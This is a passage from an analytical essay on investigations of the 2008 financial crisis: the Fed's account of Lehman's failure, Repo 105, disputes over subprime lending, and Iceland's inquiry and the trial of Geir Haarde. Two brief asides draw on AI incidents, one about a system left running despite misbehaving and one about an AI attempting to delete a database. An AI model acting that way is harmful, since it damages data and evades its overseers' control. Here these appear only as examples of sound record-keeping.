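Ball also estimated that Lehman would realistically have needed $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months, of which $66 billion would have replaced lost repo funding. A central bank can easily replace that kind of funding, because a repo lender who pulls out has to return the bond it was holding, and the borrower can then pledge the bond to the Fed. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed was accepting from other investment banks under an emergency lending programme. Even after the 16.7% discount that the Fed applied to the collateral of Lehman's New York brokerage that week, those assets would have supported a loan of $109 billion. Ball calls the $88 billion estimate speculative, and some of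 its components are guesses, but it would have to be more than $21 billion too low for Lehman's needs to exceed that loan.

The New York Fed's own staff had produced similar figures. In May 2008 they simulated a run in which Lehman lost $88 billion of repo funding and ended up $67 billion short of cash. The test assumed no help from the Fed, but the bonds returned by repo lenders would have been ample collateral for a loan to fill the gap.

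The most serious challenge to these numbers came from William Cline and Joseph Gagnon, who estimated in 2013 that Lehman's net worth was between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* cites their estimate against Ball and notes that Lehman had searched worldwide for investors and found almost none. Most of their range lies beyond the $115 billion at which the collateral would have run out, so if their estimate is right, the Fed's account may also be right.

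They relied partly on how little money was left after the bankruptcy. By March 2014 Lehman's estate had only $86 billion to pay valid creditor claims of $304 billion. Ball replies that the bankruptcy itself destroyed most of the missing value. Lehman's lawyers had prepared the largest bankruptcy filing in history in a few hours, trading partners cancelled contracts on terms that suited them, and the estate sold businesses in a hurry. But the losses he can quantify total only about $90–120 billion, roughly half the gap, and he admits that this is one of the murkiest parts of the story.

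Ball's argument is still stronger. He classed at most $62 billion of Lehman's assets as hard to value, and if all of them had been worthless, Lehman would have been insolvent by about $34 billion. Lehman could have been insolvent by $100 billion only if assets with ordinary market prices had also been badly mispriced and the bankers who searched the books for problems had missed it.

Other replies argue that a rescue would have been unwise. Money and Banking argues that a central bank which lends to a firm of doubtful solvency makes every later borrower look insolvent too. It also argues that saving Lehman would only have delayed the panic, because by one measure the US financial system was already more than $900 billion short of capital at the end of July 2008. The journalist Michael Grunwald, who helped Geithner with his memoir, makes a similar point. They may well be right, but Bernanke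 said that a rescue was impossible, not that it was legal but unwise.

### What officials analysed at the time

For its hearing in September 2010, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) assembled a chronology of Lehman's last months from internal emails and memos. Ball used it to see what the Fed's staff had worked on. In July 2008 they discussed replacing Lehman's repo lenders with Fed loans. On 10 September Geithner told working groups to develop three options, including one in which the Fed would take over from the repo lenders. A plan for the final weekend suggested support lasting from two months to a year. On the evening of 13 September, about 30 hours before the bankruptcy, a lawyer at the Fed's Board wrote that colleagues in New York thought a proposal for Lehman's repo funding was "workable and the best option we have right now".

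Ball found no sign in these documents that anyone thought the collateral was inadequate or that the law prohibited a loan. He overstates this slightly when he says that nobody discussed section 13(3). The same lawyer had asked whether one option fitted the existing lending programme or needed a new authorisation under that section. But the lawyer was asking which authority to use, and gave no hint that a loan would be illegal.

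The commissioners pressed for the missing analysis. Bernanke testified that the New York Fed had been working on it around the clock. Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, was asked whether anyone had written a report on the collateral and replied, "No. There was no time for that." The commission then asked Bernanke in writing for the size of the shortfall in dollars. His 15-page answer gave no figure. Baxter was asked the same question and wrote that a loan to the parent company "was never seriously considered". This is hard to reconcile with Bernanke's description of a weekend spent calculating whether such a loan was possible.

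Four years later, anonymous New York Fed officials told The New York Times that two teams had studied Lehman's assets and concluded that a rescue was possible. *Six years after Lehman, debating Fed independence and bank insolvency* (Pathe, 2014) reports that the teams never got through to Geithner and that the general counsel told them there was "no time" for a written analysis. If so, the lack of documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were doing relevant work without writing it down. But the teams' reported conclusion contradicts the official account.

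Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman, although only the Fed had the legal power to make it. Geithner recalled Paulson saying on a conference call that he did not want to be known as "Mr. Bailout". On the Sunday morning before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Paulson's chief of staff emailed a banker that the White House was united behind "no money". In his memoir, Paulson partly defends himself, saying that he and Geithner would have accepted public financing if it had been the only way to complete a sale.

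Besides declining to help Lehman, the Fed restricted its borrowing. It let Lehman's New York brokerage keep borrowing after the parent's bankruptcy, against collateral that included securities Lehman's own staff had called "goat poo". But the brokerage could pledge only assets it had held on the previous Friday, so Lehman could not gather collateral from the rest of the group. The Fed refused to lend to Lehman's London brokerage, though a week later it began lending to the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Baxter testified that the bankruptcy filing was the responsibility of Lehman's board, but by several accounts he had told Lehman's executives to file by midnight.

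Parts of the official account still hold up. Lehman had no buyer after Barclays dropped out, and the Fed could not give an unlimited guarantee or put capital into a firm. Officials also had real doubts about whether a loan would work. On 20 July a senior economist at the Board had warned Bernanke that even replacing all of Lehman's repo funding "would not ensure" its survival, and that a rescue would be a gamble. Baxter told the commission that a loan would have been "a bridge to nowhere", which is probably the closest any official came to giving the real reason. Officials judged that lending was not worthwhile, and later presented that judgement as a legal prohibition.

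The evidence is not enough to show that Bernanke and his colleagues lied, although the economist Arnold Kling accuses them of it in *Larry Ball Gets Pushback*. Bernanke spent the weekend in Washington and depended on phone calls from New York. By his own account, he asked Geithner about lending on "the broadest possible collateral" and Geithner said no. Bernanke may sincerely have believed that someone had done the calculations.

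### What the bankruptcy examiner found

The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate Lehman, and he could search the firm's computer systems. His team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages, according to his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010).

His best-known finding concerns an accounting device called Repo 105. A firm that borrows through a repo normally keeps both the bond it puts up and the debt in its accounts. Lehman instead recorded some repos as sales, which removed about $50 billion of assets from its accounts at the end of a quarter, and reversed the transactions in the first seven to ten days of the next quarter. This cut its reported leverage ratio by nearly two points. Lehman considered a tenth of a point significant. Executives called the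 device a "gimmick" in emails. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* reports that no American law firm would certify the deals as true sales, so Lehman relied on an opinion that the firm Linklaters had written for its European operations. The Economist (2010) reported that Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, said he had not known about the transactions, and that the auditor, Ernst & Young, defended the accounting.

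Valukas also found that Lehman had much less cash available than it claimed. On 10 September, Lehman announced a reserve of about $41 billion that it said it could turn into cash at short notice. An internal document showed that it had already pledged $15 billion of the previous day's total to other banks. By 12 September, only $1.4 billion was readily available. The Securities and Exchange Commission had known since June that $2 billion of the reserve was tied up at Citibank, and the New York Fed had known since at least July that another $5 billion was pledged to JPMorgan. Neither agency volunteered this information to the other.

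With this access, Valukas could establish who had known what and when, but not what would have saved the firm. He told Congress that no single government action would clearly have prevented the failure. His report did not directly address whether the Fed could have rescued Lehman, but it included an accounting firm's estimate, based on the prices of Lehman's shares and debt, that Lehman was insolvent by about $35 billion. Bernanke cited this estimate to the commission in his own defence. Ball objects that the share and debt prices had fallen because investors expected a bankruptcy, so they were a poor guide to what Lehman's assets were worth beforehand.

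Lehman used Repo 105 to hide how much it had borrowed, but the device hid no losses. More than 90% of the bonds involved were safe government or agency securities, and putting them back in the accounts raises assets and debts by the same amount. Repo 105 therefore doesn't prove that Lehman was insolvent, although some commentary, including Financial Advisor's *Let's Put the Lehman Bailout Debate to Rest*, has treated it as proof, and it matters more for assigning blame than for explaining what caused the failure.

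### How long outsiders waited

| Record | When the public got it | Time since the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's report, with links to Lehman's files | March 2010, unredacted in April | 18–19 months |
| The commission's chronology of internal emails | September 2010 | 2 years |
| Fed loans by borrower and day | 2011, after Bloomberg News sued | About 3 years |
| Transcripts of the Fed's 2008 policy meetings | February 2014 | Over 5 years |
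| Some of the commission's remaining files | 2016 | Over 7 years |

The delays made the official account harder to challenge while it was becoming established. Bernanke told the commission in 2010 that he had been "very, very confident" Lehman's failure would be a catastrophe. The Fed's policy committee had met the day after the bankruptcy, and Ball found that its discussion of Lehman does not fit that claim. Outsiders had to wait more than three years after the testimony to check it against the transcript. As of 2016, the Fed had still not released its legal memos on the Bear Stearns and AIG loans, and had turned down Ball's request for them. Ball published his full argument as a book in 2018, a decade after the bankruptcy.

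The Fed's account of why it did not rescue Lehman was self-serving but partly true, as an institution's account of its own failure can be. Memoirs and testimony could not show which parts were true, because the same few people produced them after settling on an explanation. The emails and stress tests were much better evidence, though they don't cover decisions that officials made by phone.

One of those gaps was avoidable. The Board's lawyers wrote a memo justifying each emergency loan the Fed made under section 13(3), but no one wrote a memo explaining why the Fed could not lend to Lehman. AI companies may have to explain their own incidents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and they could easily repeat this mistake by recording why they took an action but not why they decided against one. If a company considers shutting down a misbehaving system but leaves it running, investigators will need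 the reasons the company wrote down that day.

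## What mortgage records showed, and why agreement took so long

Outsiders who studied the Lehman decision had too few records, but economists who studied the mortgages had data on tens of millions of loans. The economists still took more than a decade to agree on something as basic as which Americans had borrowed the money. They argued about whether government housing policy had filled the market with bad loans, and whether the boom came from lending to poor people or from almost everybody borrowing more.

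### Pinto's 27 million loans

Peter Wallison built his dissent on Edward Pinto's figure of 27 million risky mortgages, which depends on what counts as risky. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) noted that "subprime" had no consistent definition and described three ways to identify such loans. In a talk that Pollock published, Edward Murphy of the Congressional Research Service explained that people in the industry used the word for a kind of lender, a kind of loan, and a borrower with a low credit score. A related term, Alt-A, generally meant a riskier loan to somebody with good credit, often with little proof of income.

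Pinto started with the loans that the industry had labelled subprime or Alt-A, and added others that he considered just as risky. These included ordinary loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660, on a scale from 300 to 850, and loans with deposits under 10% or unusual repayment terms. He counted 26.7 million such loans among the roughly 55 million mortgages outstanding in June 2008. Wallison held the government responsible for about 19 million of them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the risk on 12 million, other agencies insured or held 5 million, and he attributed another 2.2 million to the Community Reinvestment Act and a housing department programme.

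Federal bank regulators had listed a score below 660 among the signs of a subprime borrower before Pinto used that cut-off, as House Oversight Committee Republicans pointed out in a 2009 staff report, updated in 2010. Borrowers with such scores do default more often than others. But Pinto's total includes both an ordinary 30-year loan to a borrower with a score of 650 and a subprime lender's loan with payments that jump after two years, without distinguishing between them.

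Min (2011), in *Faulty Conclusions Based on Shoddy Foundations*, accused Pinto of redefining words to get a shocking number. Min contrasted Pinto's 27 million loans with the 4.58 million subprime and Alt-A loans counted by GAO, the research arm of Congress. This comparison is unfair to Pinto. GAO used a commercial database of nonprime loans that lenders had packaged into securities, so it left out loans that banks had kept. It also counted only loans still active at the end of 2009, 18 months after Pinto's date, when many of the worst had already ended in foreclosure. The right number under a conventional definition was probably higher than GAO's, though still far below Pinto's.

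### Comparing like with like

Comparing how loans performed was more useful than counting them. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission took loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660 and compared those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed with those in private-label securities, the mortgage bonds that banks and other private firms issued without government backing. By the end of 2008, 6.2% of the Fannie and Freddie loans were seriously delinquent (usually at least 90 days late or in foreclosure), compared with 28.3% of the private-label loans, according to the commission's conclusions.

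This is strong evidence against putting both groups under one label. If a low score were enough to make a loan toxic, the two rates would have been similar, but one was more than four times the other. The comparison is rough because the staff matched borrowers on credit score but not on deposit, location or type of loan. Those differences probably explain much of the gap, but Pinto's count ignores them.

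Private-label loans also went to people with weak credit much more often. Among loans made between 2001 and 2008, borrowers with credit scores above 660 received 84% of those that Fannie and Freddie acquired and 47% of private-label loans, according to FHFA, which regulates the two companies.

According to Min's figures for the whole market, the federal government, including Fannie and Freddie, owned or guaranteed 67% of mortgages but only 32% of the seriously delinquent ones. Private-label securities contained 13% of mortgages and 42% of the seriously delinquent ones. These shares imply that a private-label loan was almost seven times as likely to be seriously delinquent as a government-backed one. The Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Min worked, later gave a similar ratio, more than six, for private-label loans compared with Fannie and Freddie loans alone.

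### How relabelling reverses the verdict

Both sides could count correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 mortgages, for example, government-backed companies finance 700 and private investors finance 300.

| Type of loan | Share that default | Government-backed | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold as subprime | 30% | 20 | 80 |
| Ordinary loan, low credit score | 5% | 180 | 20 |
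| Everything else | 1% | 500 | 200 |

Suppose an analyst calls a loan risky only if the lender sold it as subprime. Private investors financed 80 of the 100 loans that meet this definition, so the private market appears responsible for the crisis. Another analyst also counts ordinary loans to people with low credit scores. The total rises to 300, of which the government backed 200, so housing policy now appears responsible, although no loan's owner or terms have changed.

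The defaults are the same under either label. Private investors have 27 defaults on 300 loans, and the government-backed companies have 20 on 700. Within the broad category of risky loans, 25% of the private ones default, compared with 7.5% of the government-backed ones. If an investigator published only a total, readers would have to accept the investigator's definition of a risky loan. With the full table, they could try other definitions and compare the results. A count of "unsafe actions" by an AI system could easily have the same problem if it combined attempts to delete a database with failures to ask permission before opening a file.

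But default rates alone can't settle what caused the crisis. Wallison argued in part that Fannie and Freddie had lowered standards across the market and inflated the bubble. If so, they indirectly caused some of the defaults on loans held by others, and a table of who held which loans would not show it.

### Fannie Mae's motives

The commission's majority concluded that Fannie and Freddie "contributed to the crisis, but were not a primary cause". It said that they had followed Wall Street into risky lending to win back market share and please investors, and that the government's housing goals had contributed only marginally. One of its arguments is weak. It correctly noted that bonds guaranteed by Fannie and Freddie had kept their value throughout the crisis and so did not cause the losses that brought down other financial firms. But investors trusted the bonds because they expected the government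 to back them. The losses went instead to the Treasury, which had put $151 billion into the two companies by the third quarter of 2010.

The two companies also bought private-label bonds. Their share of subprime bond purchases rose from 10.5% in 2001 to 40% in 2004, then fell to 28% by 2008. They never made up a majority of the market, but a buyer making 40% of purchases is big enough to affect the price.

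After the commission closed, Wallison got access to documents that Fannie had given it and found better evidence for his own case. He presented them at the 2016 conference in Pollock. In its account of how it met the goals in 2002, Fannie described cancelled vacations and admitted that staff "did deals at risks and prices we would not have otherwise done". In 2005 it told the housing department that some of these deals were losing money. In July 2007 it put the cost of meeting that year's goals at $1.156 billion. These documents are strong evidence that the goals affected what Fannie bought.

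Fannie's estimated cost of about $1.2 billion a year is small beside a $151 billion rescue, although Fannie made the estimate before losses rose sharply. Wallison also showed that loans with risky features made up less than a third of Fannie's business but caused 81% of its credit losses in 2008. The breakdown of those losses supports his case less well. Alt-A loans were 9% of the business and 46% of the losses, while loans to people with credit scores below 660 were 12% of the business and 29% of the losses. The goals rewarded loans to people on lower incomes and in particular neighbourhoods, and Min argued that Alt-A loans would not have qualified. If Min is right, Fannie had little reason to buy its costliest category of loan for the sake of the goals.

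Wallison also disputed the claim about market share. He argued that a company that wanted more business would have cut the fee it charged for guaranteeing loans, but Fannie's average fee rose from 0.219% in 2003 to 0.237% in 2007. This argument is not very convincing, because the loans also got much riskier, and an 8% increase in the fee may still have been a price cut relative to the risk.

### Tests of the Community Reinvestment Act

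The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires banks to serve all the neighbourhoods from which they take deposits, including poor ones. Regulators periodically grade each bank and can consider a bad grade as a reason to refuse when the bank applies to merge or expand. The Act did not cover independent mortgage companies, which made many of the subprime loans.

Economists at the Federal Reserve produced the early evidence. Neil Bhutta and Glenn Canner found that only 6% of the high-cost loans of 2006 were made by banks under the Act to poorer people or neighbourhoods in the banks' own examination areas. Elizabeth Laderman and Carolina Reid, at the San Francisco Fed, matched California loans to their repayment records and found that loans by covered banks in their own areas were about half as likely to go into foreclosure as loans by independent companies in similar neighbourhoods. The commission's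 majority relied on both results when it cleared the Act. The Fed enforced the Act at many banks, so its economists had some stake in the findings, but anyone could check the 6% figure against public data.

Neither study showed what the banks would have done without the Act. Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012) tried to find out in *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?*, and answered in the abstract, "Yes, it did." They reasoned that a bank would try hardest to please its examiners around the time of an examination, so they compared banks under examination with other banks lending in the same small district in the same month. In the six quarters around an examination, the examined banks lent about 5% more each quarter, and their loans defaulted about 15% more often. The effect was stronger in the districts that counted towards the Act, and strongest while private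 securitisation was booming.

Reason's *Study* (2012) presented this as refuting Democrats who denied that the Act had anything to do with the crisis, and attributed the finding to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which had only circulated the paper. The size of the effect got too little attention. If 10% of a bank's loans would normally default, a 15% increase raises that to 11.5%. With 5% more lending as well, the bank ends up with about 21% more defaulted loans. That increase matters, but it applies only to covered banks around their examinations, and mortgage defaults across the country rose several times over.

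The method may also miss part of the Act's effect, since covered banks had to comply all the time, not only when examiners were due. On the other hand, examiners review several years of lending, so it is a little puzzling that banks would take bad risks only around the time of a visit.

Robert Avery and Kenneth Brevoort published a different test in 2015. A neighbourhood counted for the Act if its typical income was below 80% of the median for the area, and the goals for Fannie and Freddie used a similar cutoff of 90%. Neighbourhoods just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical except for the policy, so if the policy caused harm, bad loans should jump at the cutoff. They found no jump for either policy. They also found that areas with more covered lenders had fewer delinquencies.

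This is probably the best single piece of evidence on housing policy, because it covers the goals as well as the Act and doesn't depend on anyone's definition of subprime. But if the goals had lowered standards everywhere, as Wallison believed, the test could not have detected it, because both sides of the line would have suffered equally. That version of his theory has not been ruled out, but only because it is so difficult to test.

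Min found Pinto's numbers similarly inflated here. Pinto attributed 2.24 million risky loans to the Act, while other researchers had found only 378,000 loans from the bubble years that were eligible for credit under it.

### Who borrowed the money?

Academic economists were meanwhile arguing about the borrowers. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi opened the debate in 2009 with *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion*. They compared ZIP codes within the same county, using lenders' reports of new mortgages, credit bureau records and tax data on income. Between 2002 and 2005, mortgage lending grew faster in ZIP codes where many people had poor credit, even though incomes there grew more slowly. This was the only period in the 18 years they studied when lending and income moved in opposite directions. The pattern was closely linked to securitisation. It also appeared in places where builders could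 easily add houses and prices had hardly risen, which suggested that lenders had become more willing to lend and weren't just responding to rising prices.

For several years most people took this to mean that the crisis began with reckless loans to the poor. That explanation suited both the left, which could blame predatory lenders, and the right, which could blame housing policy.

Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino (2016) disagreed in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*. A ZIP code's average income describes its residents, who may differ from the people taking out mortgages there. If lawyers start buying houses in a poor district, lending rises while the average income barely changes, even if no poor person has borrowed. Adelino and his colleagues therefore used the incomes on individual mortgage applications. They found that borrowing had risen at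 all income levels, that bigger loans still went to people with higher incomes, and that the poor had not taken a larger share of new lending. After 2007, middle-class and richer borrowers, and people with good credit scores, made up a much larger share of defaults than before.

Mian and Sufi replied that many of those incomes were false. For each ZIP code, they measured how fast incomes on mortgage applications had grown from 2002 to 2005 and subtracted the growth in incomes reported to the tax authorities. The gap was largest in poorer places with low credit scores, where they had also found the lending boom. Separate measures showed more mortgage fraud in these places too. A cleaner whose income was falsely recorded as $90,000 would look like a middle-class borrower, so the fraud that helped cause the bad loans had also corrupted the data economists used to study them.

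Their objection was good, but it did not show that the original story was right. Newcomers to a neighbourhood can really be richer than the residents, so not all of the gap was fraud. The finding about credit scores also didn't depend on what people wrote on their applications. Then Christopher Foote, Lara Loewenstein and Paul Willen pointed out that both sides had been counting new loans and ignoring the ones people paid off. Someone who refinances twice takes out two new mortgages but still has one debt. The three looked at outstanding debt instead and found that its distribution between rich and poor had hardly changed during the boom. Both groups' debt had grown by roughly the same percentage, so the rich accounted for most of the extra dollars.

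Murphy had noticed a similar pattern by 2016. The share of foreclosures involving people with good credit had been rising even before the bubble burst. House prices had also soared in parts of California where homes cost more than Fannie and Freddie were allowed to finance.

### Beliefs, credit and fraud

If nearly everyone borrowed more, we still need to explain why. *The Housing Boom and Bust* (Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante, 2020) applies the counterfactual test to a model of the American economy, running it with and without various changes. Easier credit on its own barely moved house prices, while a shift in beliefs about future prices produced most of the boom and bust. This result depends on how the model treats renting. In it, a family that cannot get a mortgage rents a similar house from a landlord, so easier credit lets the family buy but barely changes the number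 of people who want houses.

Daniel Greenwald and Adam Guren (2025) examined that assumption in *Do Credit Conditions Move House Prices?* If houses could never switch between being rented and being owner-occupied, easier credit would push prices up a lot. Greenwald and Guren used past changes in the supply of credit to estimate how easily houses switch, and found that they do not switch very easily. By their estimate, credit accounted for between 34% and 55% of the rise in prices relative to rents. Earlier estimates had ranged from none of the rise to almost all of it, which Greenwald and Guren could explain by the different assumptions researchers had made about how easily houses switch.

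In *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight*, Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade (2024) could study the decade after 2010, when house prices recovered. The cities with the biggest booms and busts tended to have the biggest rebounds, and ordinary causes such as incomes, amenities and a shortage of building land explained their long-run growth from 1997 to 2019. Prices would not have recovered if the boom had been baseless. Buyers were right that these cities were becoming more valuable, but they became too optimistic. When they lost confidence, foreclosures pushed prices below the level those causes justified.

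In *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of research on fraud, John Griffin (2021) gave the banks a much bigger role in the crisis. He concluded that the banks issuing mortgage bonds had knowingly misreported the quality of the loans, that appraisers had routinely inflated house values, and that lenders who tolerated fraud had gained business from those who did not. Dubious lending clustered in certain districts, which had sharper booms and worse crashes. In one study by Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana, nearly half of the securitised loans had at least one of three signs of misreporting, such as a second mortgage that the bond's documents failed to mention.

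It is hard to infer a national cause from this evidence. Fraud is more common when prices are rising, because a borrower who lied about income can sell the house at a profit, so some of the fraud was a result of the boom. Also, if selling loans to investors encouraged careless or dishonest lending, the loans that lenders sold should have done worse than similar loans that they kept. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found this for people with good credit. Prime loans with adjustable interest rates became delinquent at a 30% higher rate when private firms had securitised them. But in Elul's main estimates for subprime loans, where most people would expect the worst abuses, the securitised loans did better than the ones lenders kept.

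### Why it took so long

Public records lacked the data needed to answer the question. Lenders had to report each applicant's income and the size of the loan, but not the credit score or whether the borrower later repaid. That information belonged to credit bureaus and data companies, which sold it under licence, and even GAO had to use a proprietary database when it investigated for Congress. Fannie and Freddie began to publish records of individual loans only in 2013. The databases had no common identifier, so researchers had to match loans across them by date, amount and location, and then persuade sceptics that the matches were right.

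The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could have saved academics several years if it had finished assembling its loan-level data (records of each mortgage's terms and repayment history). It could have subpoenaed these records, whereas academics had to license them.

Developing the methods also took time. Mian and Sufi's comparison of ZIP codes was new, and its weakness became obvious only after others tried the same thing with individual borrowers. Journal publication added further delay. Adelino and his colleagues circulated their paper in early 2015 and published it in 2016, which is quick for economics. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen circulated theirs in 2016 and published it in 2021, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues had a working paper in 2021 and published it in 2024. Most specialists read the working papers, so the delay mattered less to them than to people who waited for peer review.

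Some of the wait was unavoidable, since nobody could study the recovery of house prices until they had recovered.

Economists also had interests of their own. Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein (2012) studied 19 prominent academic economists in two groups proposing financial reforms. Most had worked for, advised or had other ties to private financial firms, and they seldom disclosed this when they wrote for the public. The American Economic Association tightened its disclosure rules the same year. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the study doesn't show that they changed anyone's conclusions. There is also no good evidence that the ties slowed research on mortgages, for which missing data seems to have been a far bigger problem.

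### What economists settled, and what politicians heard

By the mid-2020s most researchers accepted that borrowing had grown among rich and poor alike, that overoptimism about house prices was a major cause, and that misreporting was common. Few thought the Community Reinvestment Act had mattered much. The housing goals had influenced Fannie and Freddie to some extent, but researchers who looked for a large effect on bad lending did not find one. They still disagreed about whether fraud had moved prices or only followed them, and about how much of the boom came from easier credit. Plausible estimates of credit's share still range from very little to about half.

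Little of this reached politics. The transcript of the House Financial Services Committee's hearing, *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), shows that positions were already fixed in February 2011. Ed Royce, a Republican, said that the Federal Reserve and the GSEs had turned a boom into a bubble, and praised Wallison's dissent. Steve Stivers, a Republican in his first weeks in Congress, said that only there could people "recognize a problem, pass a solution, and then study the problem". Maxine Waters, a Democrat, feared that colleagues would rewrite the history of the crisis to undermine the Dodd-Frank Act.

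Five years later the research on middle-class borrowers was available, and Murphy, who worked for Congress's research service, described it at the conference in Pollock. Wallison repeated the argument of his dissent there, with more documents. Philip Wallach thought the public's most popular explanation was still the greed of the big banks, partly because of the film *The Big Short*. The new findings did not help either side much, because they put much of the responsibility on ordinary homeowners and professional investors who had been wrong about house prices. Douglas Holtz-Eakin had run into the same difficulty with the dissent he wrote with two colleagues. It listed ten causes, which he told the conference "is not a clean message".

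## Iceland's Special Investigation Commission and Britain's report on RBS

Unlike the US Congress, neither Iceland nor Britain gave its inquiry into the crisis to party appointees. Iceland's parliament appointed a judge, an ombudsman and an economist, and let them read the banks' confidential records. In Britain, the financial regulator investigated the failure of RBS, which it had supervised, and a parliamentary committee had two outsiders check its report. Few people disputed the basic facts in either report, but Iceland's politicians still fought over whom to punish.

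### An inquiry that could read the loan books

Iceland's bank regulator seized the country's three largest banks, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, in the second week of October 2008. On 12 December parliament passed an act creating the Special Investigation Commission. In *Investigation*, Johnsen (2014) describes protesters drumming and burning fires outside parliament that day, and writes that parliament granted the commission exceptional powers to appease them.

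Althingi's bill, *Frumvarp til laga um rannsókn á aðdraganda og orsökum falls íslensku bankanna* (2008), required the commission to seek the truth about why the banks fell and to judge whether there had been mistakes or negligence in applying the financial rules. The commission therefore dealt with both attribution and blame, but Parliament gave criminal cases to a Special Prosecutor, whose office the UN Human Rights Council describes.

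The members of the Special Investigation Commission (2010) were Páll Hreinsson, a Supreme Court judge, Tryggvi Gunnarsson, the parliamentary ombudsman, and Sigríður Benediktsdóttir, an economist at Yale. The act that created the commission overrode bank secrecy, so they could examine the banks' loans to each borrower and publish what they found. The US commission never assembled comparable records of American mortgages.

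The Special Investigation Commission published its results on 12 April 2010 in a report of 2,300 pages. *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010) summarises its main explanation, which was that the banks had grown too fast. Their assets rose from just over one year's GDP at the turn of the century to nine times GDP at the end of 2007. By then the country's short-term debts, most of which financed the banks, were fifteen times the central bank's foreign currency reserves, so nobody could believe that the central bank would be able to rescue them. In the second half of 2007, when banks elsewhere were cutting back, the three parent companies more than doubled their lending to foreign customers. The commission inferred that many of these customers came to Iceland because other banks had turned them down.

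The loan records also showed that the principal owners of every big bank were among its biggest borrowers. The commission concluded that they had "abnormally easy access to loans", apparently because they were owners. Even the central bank had not known the extent of this lending. In September 2008 it recommended that the government put money into Glitnir, and two days after the government agreed, the central bank received a list of Glitnir's 30 largest debtors. Davíð Oddsson, who chaired the central bank's governors, told the commission he was "shocked" to learn that Glitnir's owners owed it 170 billion krónur.

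### Seven findings of negligence

The commission named seven people as negligent: Prime Minister Geir Haarde, Finance Minister Árni Mathiesen, Business Minister Björgvin Sigurðsson, the director of the bank regulator, and the three governors of the central bank. It said Haarde knew enough by mid-May 2008 at the latest to start shrinking the banks, with special laws if necessary, but failed to respond to the danger. The regulator's director had relied on informal letters when banks broke the rules. Landsbanki, for example, spent two years over the legal limit on lending to a single group and faced no consequences.

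The commission had careful grounds for finding the central bank's governors negligent. In August 2008 Landsbanki asked the central bank for £2.5 billion to help move its British savings accounts, called Icesave, from its London branch to a British subsidiary. The governors refused. The commission criticised them for failing to find out whether Landsbanki's loans were sound after hearing that British regulators doubted it, but not for the refusal itself, since the plan was very risky. This is a good way to judge a decision made in a crisis, because it depends on what the governors could have checked at the time rather than on how things turned out.

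### How parliament used the report

Haarde's government resigned in January 2009. His coalition partner, the Social Democratic Alliance, formed a new government with the Left-Greens, and the two parties won the election that April. A committee of nine members of parliament then considered whether to prosecute former ministers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Haarde v. Iceland* (2017) records these events in detail.

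The committee proposed trying the three ministers whom the commission had found negligent, and added Ingibjörg Gísladóttir, the former foreign minister and leader of the Social Democrats. Parliament voted on each of them separately in September 2010. The court's breakdown by party gives these totals:

| Former minister | Party | Negligent, according to the commission | Votes for a trial, out of 63 |
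|---|---|---|---|
| Haarde | Independence Party | Yes | 33 |
| Mathiesen | Independence Party | Yes | 31 |
| Gísladóttir | Social Democratic Alliance | No | 29 |
| Sigurðsson | Social Democratic Alliance | Yes | 27 |

All 16 members of the Independence Party voted against every trial, and all 15 Left-Greens voted for every one. Eight Social Democrats decided the outcome. All eight voted to try Haarde and six voted to try Mathiesen, but only four voted to try their own former leader and two voted to try Sigurðsson.

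Members had some respectable reasons to distinguish between the four. Haarde had the most responsibility as prime minister, and faced one more charge than the others. Sigurðsson had a partial excuse, because Haarde had not given him important information about the banks. But it is hard to believe that the eight would have voted the same way if the parties had been reversed. The commission's report gave parliament a common set of facts, and members used it to put one opponent on trial.

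The special court for ministers dismissed two of the six charges against Haarde as too vague. In April 2012 it unanimously acquitted him of three more, including the failure to shrink the banks. It did so largely because the prosecution had not shown that the steps he neglected could or would have averted the danger or greatly reduced it. This is a version of the counterfactual test, which the commission had never claimed its findings would pass. The commission's report said that by the later stages the authorities could only have limited the damage.

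The court convicted Haarde, by nine votes to six, of failing to hold cabinet meetings on the crisis. That offence required no proof that the failure had made any difference. The judges relied on the minutes of 52 meetings, which showed no discussion of the danger to the banks until 30 September 2008. Former ministers testified that they had often talked about the banks without anyone writing it down, but they did not persuade the majority. Haarde received no punishment, and the state paid his legal costs. In 2017 the European court found that the proceedings had not violated his rights.

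### The case against the commission

*The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* (2023), the English summary of a book defending him, argues that the commission was biased from the start. In March 2009, a few months into the inquiry, Benediktsdóttir told a Yale student magazine that the collapse resulted from "extreme greed" and from "reckless complacency" by the institutions responsible for regulation and financial stability. The other two members asked her to step down. She refused, and they eventually ruled that her comments were too general to disqualify her.

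This was a serious lapse, because she had said what was wrong with two of the institutions under investigation. The lapse matters less for the findings about loans, which came from the banks' own records. The book accepts that the commission "convincingly demonstrated" the banks' recklessness, and mostly disputes the blame placed on officials.

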